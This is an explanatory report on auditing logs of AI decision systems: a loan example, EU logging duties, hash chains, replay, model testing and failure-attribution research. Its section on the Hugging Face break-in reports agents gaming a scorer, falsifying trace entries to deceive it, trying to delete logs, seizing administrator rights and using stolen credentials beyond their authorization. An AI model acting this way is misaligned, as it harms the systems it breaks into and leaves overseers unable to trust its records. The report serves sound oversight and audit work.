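The agent received the postcode on the payslips, so the argument does not rule out that the postcode affected the summary. It might even have affected the score through the figures, which the agent produced. An auditor can test much of this by comparing the figures with the documents. The payslips determine her income and the length of her employment, so the agent had little freedom in reporting those. But "Income variation 31%" depends on which months the agent counted, and the address could in principle have affected that choice. The agent had much more freedom in writing the free-text summary.

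The argument requires checking every route by which the postcode could influence the result. If the lender's software used the postcode to choose between two credit bureaus, or between a strict and a lenient version of the network, the postcode would influence the result without appearing in any model's input. The log must therefore include the choices that determined what ran, and the data behind them. A simple text search can also miss the postcode when it is inside a scanned image, or when another program has converted it into map coordinates or "area 17". The argument can hardly ever be used to rule out influence through the loan officer, who may recognise a street name or hear something from a colleague, because no log records everything a person learns.

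Even a perfect log of a run leaves out what the network learned in training. The weights help determine the decision, but the log contains only their version number. If the network learned a pattern connected with certain neighbourhoods from past loans, it did so before the run that the log covers. The log does include proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a withheld attribute, but it lists them under their own names. For example, the local shops in an applicant's bank statement can indicate where she lives, but a search for postcodes will miss them. A finding that her postcode had no direct influence on the decision therefore doesn't rule out the influence of a learned neighbourhood pattern or a proxy.

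### Logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems such as the lender's to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, lists the purposes these logs must serve: detecting risks and significant modifications, letting the provider monitor the system after its release, and letting the deployer monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and not for credit scoring. The required contents include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

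Article 19 requires the provider, here the vendor, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, here the lender. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions covered by EU governance rules keep them with the records that financial law requires. Because the duty covers only logs under each party's control, the lender may hold no log of what the network received if the vendor runs it on its own servers.

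None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the lender's, with the same exemption for older systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change the wording of the three articles. They also let the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order companies under its direct supervision to keep any data and documents the office considers necessary.

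### Draft standards and OpenTelemetry

Companies will look to technical standards for the details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached its final draft in spring 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), and a September copy of StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft. In the earlier draft in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a log entry typically combines a timestamp, a source, an event type, the data and a severity level. Providers largely choose which events to log, based on their own assessment of risk. According to VDE's summary, the information to log consists mainly of errors and how the system handled them, along with context such as times and component names. Under such a standard, if a system refused someone without malfunctioning, the log could contain rather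 little about that decision.

A companion standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, adapts this work to the AI Act. The draft, released for comment in May 2026, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor could verify both and still not know what the agent had read about a particular applicant. The draft is stricter about retention. Where a harm is irreversible, providers must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it.

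The catalogue entries give May and June 2027 as publication dates for the European versions, about six months before the duties begin. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a standard to skip its formal vote if the comment stage goes well, with the comments then held over for the next edition. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will then review each standard before listing it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the law only after this listing.

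OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, already offers engineers a more practical convention. It publishes common names for the data that generative AI systems produce, so that tools from different suppliers can read the same trace. Each model call or tool call becomes a "span", a timed entry that can sit inside a larger one, such as the agent's whole run. Separate fields record the model that the software requested and the model that produced the response, so the trace can identify the model used even when the request was for "latest". In the 2025 versions, recording the instructions, messages and contents of tool calls was optional and off by default, since they can be large and sensitive. With those defaults, the lender would know that the agent processed 20,000 word fragments at 10:43, but not whether any of them was a postcode. It would also have to add its own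 fields for filter rules and the clerk's correction.

### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

The log that would settle the complaint also records the applicant's pay, debts and purchases in more detail than the lender otherwise needs. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, data protection law applies to personal data handled under the AI Act, so a duty to log does not justify keeping everything indefinitely. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to log access to the logs as well, and say that police and surveillance agencies may be interested in such records.

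Blacking out postcodes would protect her privacy but destroy the evidence in dispute. The lender could instead replace each postcode in the working copy with a code that stays the same wherever that postcode appears. An auditor could then see that the postcode on the payslip also appeared in the summary, without learning where she lives. A re-run would still require the originals. The lender could encrypt them, release them only for a complaint or an audit, and delete them once the time for complaints has passed.

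Sensitive attributes are harder to audit, because testing whether postcodes stand in for ethnic origin requires data on ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the amending law inserted, allows the use of such data in exceptional cases, if other data would not be enough and the lender deletes the sensitive data afterwards. It also forbids other parties any access to the data, so an outside auditor might have to give the lender the calculation to run and check the result without seeing the data.

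Storage is a smaller obstacle than companies may suggest, as long as the log leaves out the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each layer. If each application comes with ten megabytes of scans, the lender's 40,000 applications a year take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Activations take up far more space. A language model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces about 26 gigabytes of them while reading 20,000 word fragments. If each application were that long, the lender would have to store roughly a million gigabytes a year. Saving activations is seldom worthwhile, because anyone with the weights and the exact input can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. Labour may cost more than storage. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that developers often regard documentation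 as time-consuming and optional, especially when they work on several projects at once.

A full trace also exposes the vendor's instructions to the agent, its filter rules and the list of inputs to its network, which a competitor could copy. The log should still include these fields, but access to it should be restricted. As with the weights, an auditor could read the vendor's part of the trace on the vendor's servers, if both parts carry the same application number. The lender then depends on the vendor to keep that part for as long as the lender keeps the rest.

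## Checking that the record is complete, genuine and repeatable

The lender and the vendor each hold part of the trace, and both would prefer the complaint to fail. The finding that the scoring network never received the applicant's postcode is only as reliable as the log behind it, so an auditor first has to check that the log has no gaps, that nobody changed it afterwards, and that the logged inputs produce the logged outputs.

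### Looking for known events in the log

Reading a log does not reveal what is missing from it, so the auditor has to start with events known from another source and look for them in the log. The lender's printing firm, for instance, has a list of every decision letter it sent, and the credit bureau's invoices show how many files the lender requested. The auditor could draw 100 letters at random from the printer's list and look for the logged run behind each one. Starting with runs from the log and looking for their letters would miss any run that nobody logged.

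Even if the auditor finds all 100, other runs may be missing. If a share p of all runs is missing, the chance of finding every one of the 100 is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

For p = 3%, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A log missing 3% of its runs would therefore pass about one time in twenty, a risk auditors commonly accept. At that level of risk, the auditor can say only that no more than about 3% of runs are missing. With 40,000 applications a year, that could be 1,200 people.

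The test also fails if both sources lose the same events. If one program writes the log and orders the letters, a crash could wipe out both entries, and the log would still match the printer's list. The bureau's invoices would still show the request. Random sampling can also miss gaps that cluster. If logging failed for a single night, a random sample of 100 letters from the whole year would include one from that night only about a quarter of the time. The auditor should take extra samples from outages, software updates and days when staff worked by hand.

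An entry may also be missing a step. For the postcode complaint, the auditor has to find both the log entry for application 2207 and the call to the scoring network. Comparing totals can reveal missing calls. If the vendor billed the lender for 41,300 calls and the log contains 40,000, the lender has to account for the other 1,300.

### Hash chains and protected storage

A complete log could still contain entries that someone rewrote after the complaint arrived. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and a chain calculates each number from the new entry and the number before it:

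new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

As a toy version, multiply the previous number by 7, add the entry and keep the last two digits, starting from 0. Changing the score from 55 to 58 then changes every number from that point on:

| Entry | Original value | Chain | Altered value | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months in job | 7 | 07 | 7 | 07 |
| Score | 55 | 04 | 58 | 07 |
| Pass mark | 60 | 88 | 60 | 09 |

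A forger could defeat the toy hash by also changing the pass mark to 39, which brings the last number back to 88. Real hash functions produce much longer numbers, and their designers aim to make such substitutes infeasible to find.

The chain gives no protection if the lender keeps all of it, because the lender could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. The lender has to give the latest hash to someone else, for example by sending it to the auditor every night. The auditor can later recalculate the chain and compare the result with the hash it received. The lender could then rewrite without detection only the entries added since the last handover. Storage that allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions gives similar protection, if neither the AI agent nor the staff who run it can override the block.

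Neither method shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the logging software recorded "no address found" because it couldn't read scanned payslips, the chain would preserve that mistake. An event that the software never logged also leaves no break in the chain. To check whether an entry is true, the auditor needs a copy from someone else, such as the bureau's record of the file it sent or the letter the applicant received.

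### Replaying a logged decision

In a replay, the auditor sends the logged input to the same version of the model with the same settings and compares the result with the logged output. The scoring network should return 55 for the applicant's six figures. If it returns 61, either the log contains the wrong figures, version or score, or it omits something that affected the result. To replay the agent, the auditor supplies the tool results from the log instead of calling the tools again.

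A matching replay shows that this input can produce this output, but it doesn't show that the original run used this input. Someone who wanted to hide the postcode could delete it from the logged text, run the model on the cleaned version and log the new output. The replay would then match. Only an earlier hash or an outside copy of the original text would expose the switch.

Even an accurate log may not let an auditor reproduce a language model's output. The lender's agent ran at a temperature of 0.2, so chance played a small part in its choice of words. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable next word fragment, so the same input should give the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which the text varied anyway. The researchers gave a large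 open-weight model from the Qwen family the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 word fragments. Then 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum:

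(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and for efficiency its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can alter the last digits of the calculation for the applicant's file. This rarely matters, but when two word fragments are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. For language models, it therefore rejects the explanation engineers often give, that results vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

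The researchers rewrote the operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The change made the system slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models.

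A lender would have to turn this feature on before the disputed decision, because it can't recover the batch sizes of earlier runs. The lender should also record the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the graphics chips, can significantly change a model's responses. Models that reason at length before answering are especially affected, since a rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought.

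A replay that gives different wording is therefore weak evidence of tampering. With grey-box access, the auditor can run a better test by giving the model the logged input and output and checking the probability it assigns to each output fragment. At temperature zero, every logged fragment should be the most probable option or nearly tied with it. If the model gives a logged fragment a probability of one in a million, rounding is an unlikely explanation. Without those probabilities, the auditor can replay the run 50 times and check what matters to the complaint. If the agent words its summary in 50 different ways but always passes the same six figures to the scoring network, the variation didn't affect her score.

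### Testing which model the vendor is running

Replay relies on the vendor still running the model named in the log. A vendor might compress a model to save money or retrain it without changing its name. For the scoring network, the auditor can keep a few hundred test applications with the scores they received during the audit and resend them later, mixed in with real ones. A score that differs by more than rounding shows that something has changed.

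A language model's answers vary anyway, so the auditor has to compare two collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin named this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor puts the same prompts to the vendor's service and to a trusted copy of the model, and calculates:

difference = S(vendor, vendor) + S(copy, copy) − 2 × S(vendor, copy)

S is the average similarity of two answers drawn at random from the named sources. Suppose each answer is either "approve" or "refuse", and similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the trusted copy refuses 90% of the time and the vendor's service 60%, the difference is 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. The difference is zero if both refuse equally often. Real samples differ a little even when they come from the same model, so the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the difference,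 repeating this many times. If the random groups almost never differ by as much as the original two, the vendor is probably serving a different model. For longer texts, the researchers measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers had the same character. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published.

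A difference doesn't show what the vendor changed or whether the change did any harm. Passing the test is also only limited evidence that the model is unchanged. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests using only the text of answers are weak at detecting slight compression, or another model being substituted for only some requests. Word probabilities give a stronger test, if the vendor reveals them. The paper also discusses secure hardware that can certify which program it is running. None of these tests can establish which model ran on 3 March unless somebody ran the test at about that time.

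### The METR and Redwood investigation

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a far larger audit from records. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

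Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their two main sources. One was a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 traces, which included the agents' chains of thought and in many cases ran to millions of word fragments. The researchers also interviewed nine OpenAI staff.

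#### Tracing 100 messages

At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 traces, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI found six of the 15 in a more thorough search, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the traces covered roughly 30% of the activity. It invited the investigators back and ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This produced 1,196 traces, which it gave to the investigators, who already had some of them.

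The investigators then sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more only to an agent in the collection, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages, but that the traces contained only a little over 90% of what those agents did on the board. Some traces ended early, and others lost a section when the agent's computing environment reset.

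"Well over 95%" slightly overstates what the test shows. By the calculation used for the lender's letters, one failure in 100 is compatible with nearly 5% missing. The test also could not detect missing agents that took part in the attack without ever using the board, because the investigators drew the messages from the board and OpenAI selected the traces by searching for the board's name. The investigators found that agents had also communicated through other parts of the software store and outside services, but judged this to be a small share.

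#### False entries and missing times

In at least 96 traces, about 7%, the agents had falsified entries to misrepresent an action or its result. They expected an automated scorer to read the traces and reject flags obtained by cheating, and they wanted to deceive it, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Many agents also tried to edit or delete older entries. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded with the traces OpenAI kept, because the agents could reach only separate copies of the logs. The protected storage apparently worked, but a hash chain would not have exposed the falsified entries, because they were already false when they were recorded and had not changed since.

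Every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They acknowledge that a skilful falsification might leave nothing to find, but argue that agents capable of one would probably also have left some moderately skilful ones, and the investigators saw none. Their automated search also missed some falsifications they knew about, so the true share is probably higher than 7%.

The message board had weaker protection, since the agents could write to it. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, because they saw failed attempts at deletion and little reason for agents to attempt more. But they had no traces from the days just before the copy was made.

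The traces gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate, and the worst error was about nine hours. OpenAI's exact times for 20 actions also agreed with the estimates to within a few minutes. The estimates are accurate enough to establish that hundreds of agents joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, but not always to establish which of two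 agents had an idea first.

#### Errors of the AI analysts

The three investigators could not read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of traces.

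More subtly, the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

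GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have detected any. They spot-checked what they could, but the raw messages were hard to interpret without long stretches of context. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) reports that Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt drew the broader conclusion that we lack good ways to understand or oversee such swarms of agents.

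#### What the records showed about motive

METR concluded that most of the agents in the attack mainly wanted information about the scorer, rather than the answers to their tasks. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal it. They thought they still needed a way to make it look as if they had found the flag honestly. By 10 July, most messages on the board were about ways to trick the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work.

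The investigators also had their AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' traces. The analysts judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or traces for about 30%. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and note that the two motives were often hard to separate. The general conclusion is better supported, because it also fits what the agents had already achieved and what they were working on before the attack.

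The agents' chains of thought are still stated reasons, which may not be what caused the attack. To find out whether the agents' belief about the scorer caused it, someone would have to rerun the same model without that belief and see whether it still attacked. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95% of the agents and said its own researchers had no access either.

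The records more firmly support the finding that agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the traces found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one. The search relied on the same AI analysts, so it may have missed a few cases, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

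#### Limits on scope and access

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an analysis of events from 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the traces date from 7 July or later. The terms excluded the agents' use of similar boards during training since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The terms also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

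Critics argued that these terms were far too narrow, and that an investigation should not depend on one of the models under suspicion to read the evidence. Some also refused to call it independent, since OpenAI chose the period, controlled the data and could redact the report. For example, OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts from chains of thought. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment beyond the credits. But they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction.

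The criticism of the scope is right, and the investigators could not have resolved it by analysing the same traces better. The charge that OpenAI controlled the evidence is harder to defend in full, because the investigators' own test revealed the gap in the first set of traces, and OpenAI then supplied most of the missing data. Still, the investigators could only request data, not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds little independent confirmation, because OpenAI acknowledges in it that the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

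## Finding the decisive step and judging the reasons recorded there

A complete and genuine trace contains the step where a decision went wrong, but the auditor has to find that step because nothing marks it, and the trouble often becomes visible only several steps later. The trace also contains the reasons the agent gave. These may not be what drove the decision, so they are an unreliable shortcut.

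### Reading a trace backwards

Suppose another applicant, a warehouse worker, complains that the lender refused him a loan he could easily afford. He earns €600 a week, or about €2,600 a month. The trace of his application has ten steps.

| Step | What happened | Right, given what came before? | Result if someone corrects the step and re-runs the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the form: loan of €6,000, monthly income of €2,600 | Yes | |
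| 2 | The agent opens a payslip showing €600 for week 14 | Yes | |
| 3 | The agent records a monthly income of €600 | No | Score 67, approved |
| 4 | The agent requests the credit file: debt payments of €450 a month, none missed | Yes | |
| 5 | The agent calculates that debt payments take 75% of income | Yes | |
| 6 | The agent compares its notes with the form, sees €600 and €2,600, and keeps €600 because "the payslip is the stronger evidence" | No | Score 67, approved |
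| 7 | The agent sends six figures to the scoring network | Yes | |
| 8 | The network returns 38; the pass mark is 60 | Yes | |
| 9 | The agent writes its summary: "refuse: debt payments take 75% of income" | Yes | |
| 10 | The officer signs the refusal | Yes, if the officer only has to follow the score | |

The mistake at step 3 becomes visible at step 9, in the first text that a person reads. The summary looks odd beside the credit file, because a man with €600 a month and €450 of debt payments would probably have missed a payment.

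The auditor works backwards from the refusal, asking at each step whether it was right given the information available at that point and, if not, whether correcting it would have changed the outcome. Steps 9, 8 and 7 were right, because the summary repeats the agent's figures accurately, the network scored the figures it received, and the agent sent what it had recorded. Step 6 was wrong, and a re-run from there with the correct income ends in approval. But the false figure already existed at step 6, so the auditor traces it further back. A provenance graph makes this quick. Step 3 received a correct payslip and produced the wrong figure, so the error began there.

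Judging each step by what was known at the time stops the auditor from blaming whoever acted last. Changing the officer's signature would change the outcome too, but the officer may have done nothing wrong. A mistake is also decisive only if correcting it would change the outcome. If the agent had misspelt the employer's name at step 4, correcting the spelling would have left the score at 38.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, put this idea into a formula. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds:

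step t is decisive if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

Several steps can meet this condition, as steps 3 and 6 do here, and the decisive step is then the earliest one. Both steps are also decision points, where the system could have acted differently. An auditor should report both because they need different repairs. The lender could stop the agent from confusing weekly with monthly pay, or make the comparison at step 6 alert a person whenever two incomes disagree.

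### Agent accuracy and step accuracy

Reading traces by hand is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts label 184 failed traces, which took them about 84 hours in total. Researchers therefore try to automate the work. In automated failure attribution, a program, usually a language model, reads a failed trace and names the agent responsible and the decisive step. Two measures compare its answers with the experts' labels:

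- Agent accuracy is the share of failed traces in which the program names the right agent.
- Step accuracy is the share in which it names the right step.

A program that picked step 6 in the warehouse worker's trace would identify the right agent but the wrong step. Agent accuracy is also easy to inflate. The lender's agent carried out eight of the ten steps, so a program that always picked that agent would often be right even if it ignored the trace.

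The 184 traces form the Who&When benchmark, on which most later work builds. They come from 127 systems in which several language-model agents cooperate on research questions. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 short traces, and a team designed by engineers produced 58 longer ones. In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the decisive step was right only 14.2% of the time.

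### Results from 2026

Newer methods do much better, partly because they give the language model less to read. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter that runs before the language model. A small neural network learns from successful runs to compress each step into a few numbers and then reconstruct the step from them. It reconstructs steps badly if they are unlike anything in those runs. DuoTrace keeps the most suspicious fifth of the steps, along with the steps immediately before and after each in the chain of calls, and passes them to a language model, which makes the final judgment.

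Adding DuoTrace to an attribution method called CORRECT raised agent accuracy on the 184 failures from 62.5% to 72.3% and step accuracy from 41.9% to 50.0%. The combination identified the correct step in 58.7% of the short traces but only 31.0% of the long ones. The filter measures how unusual a step is, not whether it caused the failure. If an agent often mistook weekly pay for monthly pay in runs that still succeeded, the filter would classify the mistake as normal.

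*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which breaks the task into smaller questions instead. AgentScope turns the trace into a graph, with a short structured note on the purpose, action and result of each step. It then checks separately for ten kinds of failure, such as an endless loop or an action that contradicts the reasoning just before it. It collects all the candidates before choosing one.

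To test AgentScope, the researchers took successful runs, inserted a known kind of failure at a known step, and checked the resulting 303 traces by hand. Running on GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, AgentScope found the step in 28 to 31% of cases, compared with 2 to 4% for the same models given the whole trace in one pass. This test favours AgentScope, because the inserted failures came from the same list of ten kinds that it checks for. On Who&When with GPT-5.1, it did no better than simply prompting the model about each step in turn.

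Long traces are hard partly because a mistake leaves louder evidence later on. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover, and those failed attempts look worse than the click. Their method, SOAP, has an open-weight model read the trace. It gives each step a suspicion score based on the model's activations, and uses the model's attention to estimate how much each later step draws on each earlier one. It then passes suspicion back:

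new score = own score + γ × weighted average score of the later steps that draw on it

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count. In the warehouse worker's trace, suppose step 3 scores 3, step 9 scores 4 and every other step scores 1. If γ is 1 and only step 9 draws on step 3, the new score for step 3 is 3 + 4 = 7. Step 9 gets 4 + 1 = 5, because only the signature at step 10 follows it, and no other step can exceed 5. The top score therefore moves from step 9, where the problem shows up, to step 3, where it began. The auditor doesn't need the weights of the lender's agent, because a different model can read the trace.

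The newest general-purpose models have caught up with many of these specialised methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues simply asked five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, to name the failing step.

| Method | Step accuracy, short Who&When traces | Step accuracy, long Who&When traces |
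|---|---|---|
| DuoTrace with CORRECT | 59% | 31% |
| AgentScope with GPT-5.1 | 25% | 22% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34% |
| Five recent large models, asked directly | 43–52% | 25–39% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies did not all test on the same traces. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply a test set of 28 long traces, so one more correct answer adds almost four percentage points.

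Their main experiment used much smaller open models. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to recognise the labelled step. On the short traces, probes found the step 37 to 48% of the time, while the best of three ways of prompting the same models found it 11 to 24% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the failure than their answers contain. However, the probes learned from labelled examples, so their accuracy may reflect the annotators' habits as well as what the models encode.

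For an auditor, fuller records may be worth more than a better program. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures from three agent systems and recorded what each component received as well as what it produced. Who&When mostly contains outputs, and they judge that at least 21% of its failures cannot be reliably attributed from those alone. They had an attribution agent built on GPT-4o investigate the same failures with different parts of the record:

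| Evidence | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace, with inputs and system design | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and the ability to re-run steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

GPT-4o is an old model, so the differences between rows matter more than the absolute scores. Without the payslip that went into step 3 of the warehouse worker's trace, nobody could tell whether the agent had misread it or the payslip was wrong. Re-running added less, perhaps because of how the researchers used it. Their agent proposed up to three candidate steps, steered the system away from the suspected mistake, and observed only the next three steps. This can show that behaviour improved over those steps, but not that the outcome would have changed.

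Early mistakes remained the hardest to find. In one of the three systems, the attribution agent identified 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. An auditor can use a program with error rates like these to decide which steps to read first, but not to assign blame. Another reason to check its verdicts by hand is that the AI analysts in the METR investigation tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

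### Why experts disagree about the decisive step

A step accuracy of 50% means that the program agreed with the label half the time, and the label may itself be open to dispute. The warehouse worker's trace has at least three defensible answers:

- Step 3, because the earliest correctable mistake happened there.
- Step 6, because the agent's task there was to catch such mistakes, and until then the system could still recover.
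- Step 10, if the lender's procedure requires the officer to compare the summary with the documents.

Chen, Wang and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable. They treat an error as recoverable while a later component is still responsible for correcting it, so they would choose step 6 or step 10, depending on who was responsible for the last check. Bi and colleagues instead select the failure that best explains the bad outcome.

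Similar-sounding definitions of the decisive step can differ. Zhang, Yin and colleagues correct one step and then adjust all later steps "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive, however trivial, because a run with no mistakes after that point would succeed. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct the step and let the system continue, even if it makes more mistakes. Correcting a misspelt employer's name would then leave the refusal in place, so the misspelling would not count as decisive. An auditor should use this version because it describes what the lender's system would have done.

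Bi and colleagues dispute one of the Who&When labels on similar grounds. The experts had blamed step 4, where an agent searching the web retrieved a page of results without extracting anything from it. They argue that this was a reasonable intermediate step and that the agent could still have succeeded. The more serious failure came around steps 11 to 15, when the agent kept clicking on the same page and learned nothing. The run ended because a content filter blocked a request.

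How much experts disagree depends on what researchers ask them. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) let three experts mark as many steps as they liked in each of 289 traces. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. For example, one expert might expect the agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

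Agreement was much higher in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), where three annotators each chose a single critical step. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.91 on customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding tasks averaging 120 steps. Experts may therefore agree on the worst step but disagree about how many lesser steps to blame. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to the failure instead of choosing one. For instance, if an agent repeats a failed query, every repetition after the first counts.

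In and colleagues go further and argue that language models only seemed bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they compared the models' rankings of suspicious steps with experts' votes, all the models did far better than chance. The argument is only partly convincing, because a ranking can earn credit without putting the right step first, so a model can score well and still have low step accuracy. The results do support giving an auditor a ranked list instead of a single verdict.

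Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a more basic problem with the labels. They studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers, where software can check after each step whether the customer's request could still be fulfilled. Only 66 of one model's 596 failures included a step that made success impossible. In the others, the agent had mostly just given up, and by convention the label went to the point where it stopped.

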